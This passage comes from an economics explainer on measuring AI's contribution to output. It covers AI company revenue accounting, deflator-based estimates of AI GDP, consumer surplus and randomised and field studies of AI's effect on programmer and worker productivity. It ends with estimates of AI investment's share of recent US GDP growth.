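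In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. A month later Axios corrected this to $50 billion in Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI had given investors the higher figure, calculated using Anthropic's method, so that they could compare the two companies.

The difference lies in sales through partners. Many businesses buy AI through a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which rents out computing power and also resells models. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called gross counting. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales, which is called net counting. According to Semafor, that share is $20 of every $100.

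With the 20% share, it is possible to work out roughly how much OpenAI's partners sell. Switching to gross counting adds the other 80%, and it added $20 billion:

partner sales = $20 billion ÷ 0.8 = $25 billion

OpenAI would then count $5 billion of that $25 billion, plus $45 billion from its own customers. The real split probably differs a little because the shares vary between contracts.

Both methods comply with accounting rules. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) says the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. Net counting would lower Anthropic's figure by only 6% to 10%, according to the article's source, which would bring $81 billion down to between $73 billion and $76 billion. OpenAI's figure still includes the 20% of revenue that it passes to Microsoft, according to The Decoder's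 *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

Gross counting is the better measure of what buyers pay for AI, and it puts the two companies' combined revenue at about $151 billion, still less than 0.5% of US GDP. The choice of counting method matters a good deal to investors but hardly affects any conclusion about the economy.

### Counting the same dollar at every stage

A larger error comes from adding up the sales of different AI companies. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an application that drafts contracts. The application's developer pays $60 to a model company, which pays $30 to a cloud company, which spends $15 on chips. The four sellers report total sales of $205, although the law firm paid only $100. Subtracting each seller's purchases from its sales leaves value added of $40, $30, $15 and $15, a total of $100.

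Real companies' sales overlap in the same way. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent about $12 billion on computing, much of it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies count that money as revenue too, so adding their AI sales to Anthropic's counts it twice. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that companies producing AI models now account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. Gross output is total sales before subtracting purchased inputs, so their finding shows how much these companies sell rather than how much they add to GDP.

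Some of these companies also invest in their own customers. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the money that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic therefore comes back to them as sales. Ehsan concludes that it is hard to tell how much of the demand for their cloud services would exist without these investments. This problem mostly affects figures for cloud and chip sales. It affects Anthropic's revenue only where the customer is another AI company spending its investors' money.

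### When revenue misleads

Critics often object that AI companies sell below cost, but revenue is a floor on the value to customers even then, because a customer who pays $20 for something thinks it is worth at least $20. Selling below cost does mean that the service may cost more to provide than it is worth to anyone. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a gap nearly as large as its annualised revenue.

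Anthropic's accounts suggest that this is not happening with its customers as a whole. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve them, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so they pay far more than the running cost. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing to develop future models, and investors have had to cover part of that research. If Anthropic must continue the research to keep its customers, it belongs in the cost of serving them, and the margin looks much thinner.

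Trial purchases are a better reason for doubt. A firm that spends $2,000 on subscriptions to see what they can do may learn that it has no use for AI. The median finance chief in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues reported no productivity gain in 2025 but planned to spend far more in 2026. Those purchases show what firms hope to gain. Renewals over several years would be much better evidence that firms benefit.

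Revenue also misses a lot of value. People who use a free chatbot add nothing to revenue unless the company shows them advertisements. Price cuts reduce revenue even when customers get the same service or a better one. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices for new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its customers were better off by about that amount.

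The floor can also be far below the true benefit. Using data on hours saved, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI may have raised US productivity by up to 1.3% by August 2025. More than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales were equal to about a third of that percentage of GDP. Even if the true gain was only half the estimate, users get much more from AI than they pay for it.

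### From $219 billion of computing to a 24-fold rise in output

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated how much AI the US produces. They started with projections of the electricity that AI data centres use, worked out how many hours of computing it could supply on each type of chip, and multiplied those hours by the price of renting the chips. Estimates based on chip sales broadly agreed with their results.

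They then adjusted for quality. Statisticians use a deflator, or price index, to convert spending into real output. If people spend the same amount on computers this year as last year but each computer is twice as good, real output has doubled. For AI, Korinek and McKelvey used prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models. They grouped models by their scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each group.

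The price of processing a given amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell by 97% a year, or about 35-fold. But models have also been giving longer answers, by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which uses up part of the saving:

fall in the effective price = 35 ÷ 2.2 = 16-fold, or 94% a year

By comparison, statisticians regard quality-adjusted price falls of 20% to 30% a year as exceptional even in fast-moving industries such as computer chips. The next step applies the 16-fold fall to inference, which means running finished models for users. Spending on it rose about 2.4-fold a year:

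growth in inference output = 2.42 × 16 = 39-fold

The other half of AI computing goes into research and training new models. Computing capacity roughly tripled each year, and better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third of the previous year's level, so output rose about ninefold a year. Averaging the increases for the two halves, 39-fold and ninefold, gives a 24-fold increase, or growth of about 2,300% a year.

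The half-and-half division is an assumption based on anecdotal evidence, because AI companies rarely say how they divide their computing. The estimate also depends on using a simple average, which favours the faster-growing half. A geometric average, which is closer to how statisticians combine such figures for GDP, would give about 19-fold growth.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine all the country's data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity and human labour and sells AI services to the mainland. The island's GDP is the value of its AI services and newly trained models, minus those imports.

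| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| AI GDP in current dollars | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP at 2023 prices, adjusted for quality | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |

The AI economy of 2025 was about as large as the sales of US passenger airlines when measured in current dollars, but as large as the entire US economy when measured at 2023 prices.

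### Does a benchmark point have a constant value?

The $31 trillion is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, but people would never have bought that much at those prices. People who would request summaries of only the reports they need at a dollar each would request many more at six cents, including some they barely read. The extra summaries are worth something, but much less than a dollar each.

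Conversable Economist makes a related objection to adjusting for quality at all. More speed and capability may be worth a lot up to a point and little after that, so a 20-fold increase in what AI can do need not make it 20 times as valuable. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

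Test scores can also understate an improvement. If an AI model makes a serious mistake in one invoice out of ten, somebody must check every invoice. If the rate falls to one in ten thousand, the firm may be able to stop checking and save an employee's salary, though the test score rises by only a few points. So there is no reason to expect a point to be worth the same at every level of performance or to every buyer.

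Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on the 94% figure. The $600 million it lost to price cuts and discounts was about 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. At that pace, prices would fall by about 13% a year. The two figures measure different things, because the 13% ignores the improvement customers got by moving to better models. But the comparison shows that the 94% describes how quickly the price of last year's capability falls. Many businesses would rather pay a similar price for this year's capability, and the deflator cannot measure how much more that is worth to them.

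The method also combines prices from one source with spending from another. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to the cheapest model, while a bank with a contract and a security review cannot. Korinek and McKelvey also estimate spending from the cost of computing, which requires assuming that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same. But even if the effective price had fallen fourfold a year instead of 16-fold, inference output would still have grown nearly tenfold. There is strong evidence that the quantity of AI has grown extremely fast, but only weak evidence of its value.

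### Why most of it disappears from GDP

AI GDP grew nearly 28-fold in real terms in 2025. If households and other final buyers bought all of the output, the amount this growth would add to US GDP would depend on which year's prices are used to value it, because prices fell so far. The figures below are based on a US GDP of about $30 trillion.

| Prices used | AI GDP in 2024 | AI GDP in 2025 | Addition to US GDP |
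|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 prices | $102 billion | $2.8 trillion | 9% |
| 2025 prices | $9 billion | $251 billion | 0.8% |

US statisticians use the geometric average of two such growth factors, which here gives about 5%. Roughly half a point of this comes from higher spending and would appear even without a quality adjustment. The remaining 4 points or so match Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for 2025. Their upper bound for 2024 is 2 points.

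If 4 points were the true figure, official statistics would be missing more growth than most forecasters expect from AI at its peak. But most AI output is an intermediate input, used up by other firms in making something else. Suppose an accounting firm spends $1 million on AI in each of two successive years and gets 16 times as much AI in the second. With a deflator that falls 94%, the AI company's real output rises 16-fold. The accounting firm's real inputs of AI rise by the same amount, and statisticians subtract those inputs from the firm's output. The two changes cancel, so GDP rises only if the firm produces more or better accounting.

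A better deflator would therefore make the AI industry look far more productive and its customers less so, with little effect on the total.

Some AI output goes to final buyers. Households pay for subscriptions, foreigners buy exports, and under international rules adopted in 2008, research counts as investment, so GDP should include the training of new models. Chips and data centres also count as investment, but as products of other industries. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers other than businesses that pay by use. If final buyers took a fifth of all AI output, the upper bound of 4 points would fall to about 0.8. OpenAI probably sells a larger share to households, which would raise this figure. Even 0.8 would be too high if a benchmark point is worth less than the deflator implies.

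Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that the error in today's headline GDP is large. They note that economists looked for similar errors when computer chips and the internet spread, and found them too small to explain the slow productivity growth at the time. Chips improved rapidly for decades, but their prices fell almost as fast, so they remained a modest part of the economy.

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) argue that the gains from better chips were limited because people still had to use them, whereas AI could replace those people. Once firms compare the price of AI with a worker's wage instead of the price of last year's AI, the price of AI may stop falling so quickly, and growth in computing would then translate more directly into GDP growth. They ask statistics agencies to start building separate accounts for AI before that happens.

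In contrast to the experience with chips, spending on AI computing has more than doubled every year while the effective price fell 16-fold. If AI were a poor substitute for other inputs, its share of spending should have shrunk as it got cheaper. The growth may mean that AI can replace a wide range of other inputs, which would support the optimists in the dispute over weak links. But new users, better models and spending on training would have raised the total anyway, so the trend is not a clean measure of how easily AI replaces other inputs.

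### What people would need to be paid to give AI up

GDP misses the value of AI most completely when people use it at home. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 puts the US consumer surplus from generative AI, the value users get above what they pay, at $172 billion a year. That is about 0.5% of GDP, or around $640 for each American adult. The surplus is more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, although that revenue also includes sales to businesses and other countries.

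Estimates like this come from choice experiments. Researchers offer people different sums to give up a product for a month, and each person chooses between the money and keeping access. If half of users would give up AI for $50, the typical user values a month of it at about $50. Responses to other offers, such as $5, $20 or $200, show how the value varies, and researchers can then scale the average up to the whole population.

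This method works even when the product is free, so economists have used it for search engines and social networks. Its main weakness is that the offers are often hypothetical. Someone who will never receive the $50 has no reason to think carefully about whether it is enough. Researchers can make some of the offers real by paying people who accept and checking that they stay away from the product, but this is expensive, and the ban is hard to enforce when the product is available on every phone.

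The wording of the offer also matters, because people usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. A user who would want $50 to stop using chatbots might refuse to pay $20 for a subscription. A few people who demand thousands of dollars can raise the average a lot. A student may also ask for a high price because classmates would still have AI, even if the class as a whole would be no worse off if nobody had it.

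The $172 billion should not be added to GDP as AI's contribution. Every product gives its buyers some surplus, including the products AI replaces, and GDP leaves all of it out. Some respondents will also be thinking of how AI helps them at work, where GDP already counts any extra output. The estimate is still useful as a measure of welfare. Generative AI was hardly available to consumers before late 2022, so nearly all of the gain arose in a little over three years, at a rate equivalent to about 0.15% of GDP a year. This is roughly the same as the lower forecasts of AI's effect on measured growth.

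New products have caused errors of this kind before. US statisticians were slow to include mobile phones in the consumer price index. A 1999 study by the economist Jerry Hausman, which Korinek and McKelvey cite, found that this delay led them to overstate inflation in telephone services by about 2.3 percentage points a year. Free chatbots are harder to include because they have no price. Korinek and McKelvey avoid this problem by measuring the computing used by chatbots, both free and paid, but this reflects the cost of providing the service rather than its benefit to users.

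AI use at home can lower GDP. GDP leaves out most unpaid work in the home, such as an evening spent on a tax return. If a chatbot cuts that job to an hour, the person gains free time and GDP stays the same. If the chatbot replaces an accountant who charged $200, GDP falls by $200 unless the person spends the money on something else. The household is better off in both cases.

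## Do time savings on tasks become more output?

Most exposure estimates value an hour saved by AI about the same as any other hour of work. Few economists doubt that AI sped up most of the tasks in the trials behind those estimates, but they disagree about how much of that gain reaches customers as better or cheaper products and services. The best evidence comes from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and nearly every step of their work leaves a record.

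### What randomised trials have found

When people choose whether to use AI, users may be faster than non-users because quick workers like new tools, or because people save AI for easy jobs. Randomised trials are the best method for establishing cause because researchers assign the tool at random. The two groups should then be similar in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure, so a clear difference in results must come from the AI.

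*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first such trials, run in May and June 2022. The researchers hired 95 programmers through a freelancing site and asked everyone to write the same simple web server. They gave a random group access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. The Copilot group took 56% less time.

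Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals office writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and their work scored 0.45 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average writer above two thirds of the people working without AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices improved by 30% or more, while the most experienced agents barely improved. The employer introduced the assistant in stages rather than assigning it randomly, so this evidence is slightly weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. Acemoglu's 27% estimate of labour savings comes from the writing trial and an early version of this study.

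Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers in ordinary jobs. Developers given access to a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the gains were larger for the less experienced.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, in which 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education answered an email from a fictional boss by working out what had gone wrong in a business. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group. With an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both groups did much better and the gap shrank to 0.14. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI, and those who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, so they had not simply let it think for them.

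### What a task trial leaves out

Acemoglu's objection that the trials covered easy tasks applies to most of the research. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that more than 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Gains were 20% to 60% in controlled trials but 15% to 30% in field experiments, where people did their normal jobs. In a trial with 758 management consultants, AI helped them finish 12% more tasks and work 25% faster on problems it could handle, but it made their results worse on a problem chosen to be too hard for the AI.

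Trials are also slow to appear in print. Journals published the experiments by Cui and colleagues and the consulting trial in 2026, when the tools tested were already several years old. Most trials are short, which can bias the results either way. Participants have no time to learn how to use AI well, but they also never have to maintain the code or deal with the client afterwards. The rest of the firm also stays the same, including who approves the work, how many people are on the team and what the firm sells.

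Few trials measure revenue or profit, but Otis, Clarke and colleagues did in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on either. Businesses that were already doing well did better with it, while those doing badly did worse. Because the AI gave advice rather than speeding up a task, the experiment doesn't directly test time savings, but it shows that help with individual decisions doesn't necessarily improve a business's results.

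### Slower with AI while feeling faster

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, designed a trial around real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) criticised some earlier studies for using artificial tasks, such as the web server in the 2022 trial. They argued that Copilot's model had probably seen many similar servers during its training. They criticised other studies for counting pieces of finished code, a number that can rise if people split the same work into smaller pieces.

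They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined every task before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task.

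The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they understood their own work well and misjudged only the effect of AI.

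Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from the AI, which lacked their unwritten knowledge of how everything fitted together.

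Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, and say it is compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. Because the study had only 16 developers, the slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers' error in judging their own speed may matter more widely, because workers answer the same kind of question in surveys. In a later review of the evidence, METR (2026) knew of no other study that had compared beliefs with measured times for the same people. So nobody knows how far off office workers' survey estimates of hours saved might be.

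### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result is clearly different from zero, since the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

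METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her two hours out of ten, or 20%. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no time saved.

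The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a single task had taken.

METR thinks developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than they had a year earlier, and that its new figures are too low. Both are likely, given how much the tools improved. But a developer's refusal to work without AI is weak evidence that it makes them faster. Some developers in the first trial said AI made the work less tiring, and people may insist on a tool for that reason alone. The 19% slowdown remains a sound result for early 2025, but it does not show how current tools affect speed, and the new trial does not provide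 a reliable newer figure.

METR (2026) avoided the refusal problem by having a language model read 5,305 records of seven METR staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated speed-ups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. Like Anthropic's estimate from conversations, these figures depend on a model's guesses, and nobody did the tasks by hand to check them.

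### From a saved hour to a useful one

Even a perfect measurement of time saved would leave open what happens to the rest of the job. Take a developer who works 40 hours a week and spends 30% of them, or 12 hours, writing code. AI halves that to six hours, which frees 15% of her week. Work that used to take 40 hours now takes 34:

40 ÷ 34 = 1.18

Her output rises by about 18% only if she uses the six free hours as productively as the other 34, which means spending them on the whole job, including the planning, testing and meetings that the extra code requires. If half of the free time goes on email or an earlier finish, the gain is 9%. If she spends half of it correcting the AI's code, the gain is 8%. If a colleague has to approve everything she writes but has no time to approve more, customers get no more than before.

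She could do a little better than 18% by shifting towards work that AI speeds up. Such shifts also make time savings hard to interpret, as METR (2026) showed in May with another example. An engineer writes four documents and four code changes a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code changes, so in the same eight hours she produces four documents and eight changes.

She is 33% more productive measured by her old workload, which would now take six hours instead of eight, and 50% more productive measured by her new workload, which would have taken 12 hours without AI. The gain in the value of her work should lie between the two if she chooses her tasks sensibly. One simple formula for how documents and code combine puts it at 41%. The gap between the two measures widens as AI gets faster. If AI sped up code changes fivefold in METR's example, the measures would show gains of 67%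 and 200%, and the same formula would put the gain in value at 124%.

People who estimate how long their current work would have taken without AI give the higher measure, which includes what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", the ones people do only because AI has made them quick. A researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week and report a huge speed-up, although the project hardly needed the display.

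METR asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value between February and April 2026. The median reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people contacted by email took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

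### Twice as many code changes, with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a whole company got faster at writing code. In June 2025, the technology chief of the mid-sized software company told its engineers to produce twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

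The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. There was little sign that developers had gamed the target, since the typical change got bigger. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

AI may not have caused all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. AI tools such as automated reviewers could have caused some of that shared increase, so they put the total effect between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. Even the lower figure is less certain than a trial result because the developers chose when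 to start using AI and how much to use it.

The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, which took place in large, old projects. The company paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

Human review did not keep up with the increase in code. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers made up for the shortfall, and covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

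The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it is a crude test because it misses security holes, service failures and code that becomes harder to modify over the years. Colleagues who check the code less closely may also find fewer mistakes to reverse. If such problems appear later, part of the measured gain was only postponed work. A count of pull requests also can't show whether customers got twice as much from the product.

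### From 17 times the code to 1.3 times the releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who started using AI with similar developers who were active a year earlier. They separated three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The last column of the table combines all three.

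| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | All tools, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

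Each stage needs work that AI did less of. Somebody has to decide which changes belong together, review them, and test whether they work with the rest of the program. A release may also have to wait for parts written by other people. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code coming into a stage and the human effort there, half the value of 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute's model of the whole economy. Free labour on 30% of tasks could raise output by only about 60% at an elasticity of 0.25, compared with about 100% at 0.5. The 0.25 estimate is based on autocomplete alone and a highly simplified model, so it is a rough guide even for software.

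The newer agents increased the number of pull requests by more than that model predicts from the growth in lines of code. This suggests that AI has started to help with the later stages too, and that the losses may shrink.

The 180% rise in commits overstates the increase in total code because it is an average across developers, and the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had previously made more than three quarters of all commits. Weighting each group by its earlier commits lowers the average increase for these agents from 109% to about 70%. The same calculation for all three generations suggests that total commits roughly doubled rather than nearly tripled.

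Adoption was not random either, since people may start using a new tool just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying their method to tools without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from a paid GitHub subscription, but a 23% increase from Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the AI effect, but not most of it.

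The 30% rise in releases could understate the growth in output. A team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without publishing more often. The gain in finished software is probably between 30% and the far larger figures for code.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect across programmers in general, including many who hardly used AI. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (small units of code) in the US, but raised the amount of code people contributed by only 3.6%. Most of the AI's code apparently replaced code people would have written anyway. The share of code that AI writes, which technology companies often quote, is therefore a poor guide to how much more they produce.

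### More apps, but no more use of them

Finally, a gain in output can be lost in the market if people don't use more of what is produced. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, according to Demirer and colleagues. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But the total use of each month's new apps and extensions, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, did not rise in any of the three stores.

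One explanation is that the extra apps are poor. AI makes it easy to produce an app that runs, but a good product still takes testing and many rounds of improvement. The other explanation is that users have no more time or attention than before, so new apps compete for the same hours. The data cannot separate the two. Better AI could solve the quality problem but may not help if the limit is users' attention.

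Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the new apps did not benefit users by matching their tastes more closely, because a growing share found almost no audience. In Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. This conclusion seems too strong, because the number of new apps at least doubled while the share that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from about 21% to 14%. More apps therefore probably found a small audience than before.

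App stores also leave out software that firms buy from each other or build for their own use. A program that helps a warehouse plan its deliveries can raise output even if it has no download count.

### Which results carry over to the economy

The trials provide good evidence that AI based on language models speeds up many well-defined tasks and usually helps beginners most. The size of the gain is much harder to generalize. A 56% time saving on writing a web server applies to similar tasks, but applying it to all programming will give too high a figure. Doubled pull requests and a 180% rise in commits are even less suitable for forecasting, because they measure an early stage of production.

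Gains probably shrink between stages in other industries too. A lawyer's draft needs a partner's approval, and a new drug needs clinical trials however quickly a chemist finds it. But the exact ratio, a 180% gain in commits that becomes a 30% gain in releases, is specific to software. Computers can test code automatically and copy it for almost nothing, but they can't do this for most products. On the other hand, a firm that uses AI to serve its existing customers at lower cost doesn't need anyone to discover a new app.

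Early users may also gain more than later ones. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish*, argues that high forecasts implicitly extend the gains of the most exposed early adopters to everyone else. He proposes to test this with linked records of Canadian firms and workers, but has so far tried the method only on artificial data. Until there are results from real data, it is safer to assume that the next firms to adopt AI will gain less than the first.

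An experiment that assigned AI to whole firms at random would answer the question much more directly. The results would include the time lost to review and coordination and any gain from reorganising the work. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 515 fast-growing startups. A randomly chosen group learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and those firms found 44% more uses for it. The design also avoids METR's recruitment problem, because nobody has to give up AI. Researchers could also randomly assign larger AI budgets to firms, or randomise which departments of a big company get a new system first.

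The main obstacle to a firm-level experiment is the number of firms it would need. If annual sales growth has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across firms, an experiment needs about 1,100 firms for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% gain from AI, and about 28,000 for the same chance of detecting a 1% gain. The researchers would also have to follow the firms for several years and measure value added rather than code or sales.

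Even then, some of the treated firms' gains might come from customers who left their rivals. Researchers could capture much of that effect by randomly assigning whole towns or local industries, at least for businesses such as builders and accountants that compete mainly with their neighbours. For software, which sells worldwide, they would also have to track rivals' sales.

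## How much of recent GDP growth comes from AI investment?

Building and equipping a data centre counts towards GDP, so AI can raise GDP before it makes workers more productive. This investment has been large enough to affect US growth since early 2025, but economists have produced very different estimates of its contribution from the same official data. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). A St. Louis Fed analysis, *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), puts the share at 39% for the first nine months of that year. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution at 0.4 percentage points for the whole year. Goldman Sachs's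 chief economist, Jan Hatzius, called the contribution "basically zero", Gizmodo reported.

The economists largely agree on what companies spent. Most of this gap comes from how much of that spending they count as AI, whether they subtract imports, and what they divide by.

### How $100 of servers adds $20 to GDP

GDP is also the sum of what everyone spends on a country's output:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

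If a cloud company spends $100 on servers, of which $80 pays for imports, investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $80. GDP therefore rises by $20, the value of the work done in the US. Statisticians subtract the $80 because investment includes the full price of the servers, wherever they come from, not because imports harm growth.

Imported AI equipment adds to investment but is subtracted from GDP as an import, and it is easy to report only one of these effects. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites analysts who calculated that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn, counts both effects and finds that they roughly cancelled out in that quarter.

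Subtracting imports matters just as much for 2025, when most of the servers came from Mexico and Vietnam. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) uses categories much like Furman's and subtracts technology imports. This reduces AI investment's contribution to first-quarter growth from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. The contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2. The paper puts the average at around 20% of growth, although its rounded figures give nearer 15%.

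The right amount to subtract for imports is uncertain. US trade figures don't separate data-centre servers from consumer laptops, so Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, scaled computer imports down to allow for consumer goods. But computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports, according to Axios (2026), and a correction for computers alone leaves out the cooling, electrical and networking equipment that makes up much of the rest.

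Timing can also distort the estimate for a single quarter. Servers count as imports when they enter the country, and as inventories if they then sit in a warehouse. An analyst who subtracts all imports but adds only installed equipment will underestimate AI's contribution to growth when companies are stockpiling. This may have happened in the third quarter of 2026, when, according to Kommersant, buyers were hurrying to beat a 15% tariff due in December.

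### A share of growth depends on the rest of the economy

When Furman made his calculation, official data showed the economy shrinking at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and growing at 3.8% in the second. That averages 1.6%, so his 92% is about 1.5 percentage points of growth. Growth over the first nine months averaged 2.5%, so Patro and Rubinton's 39% is about one point. Furman's estimate is one and a half times theirs in points, but more than twice theirs as a share of growth.

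Most of the difference comes from the third quarter of 2025. Technology investment slowed that quarter, and GDP grew 4.3%, mainly because consumers spent more. Even if AI had kept adding 1.5 percentage points, its share of growth over the nine months would have dropped to about 60%.

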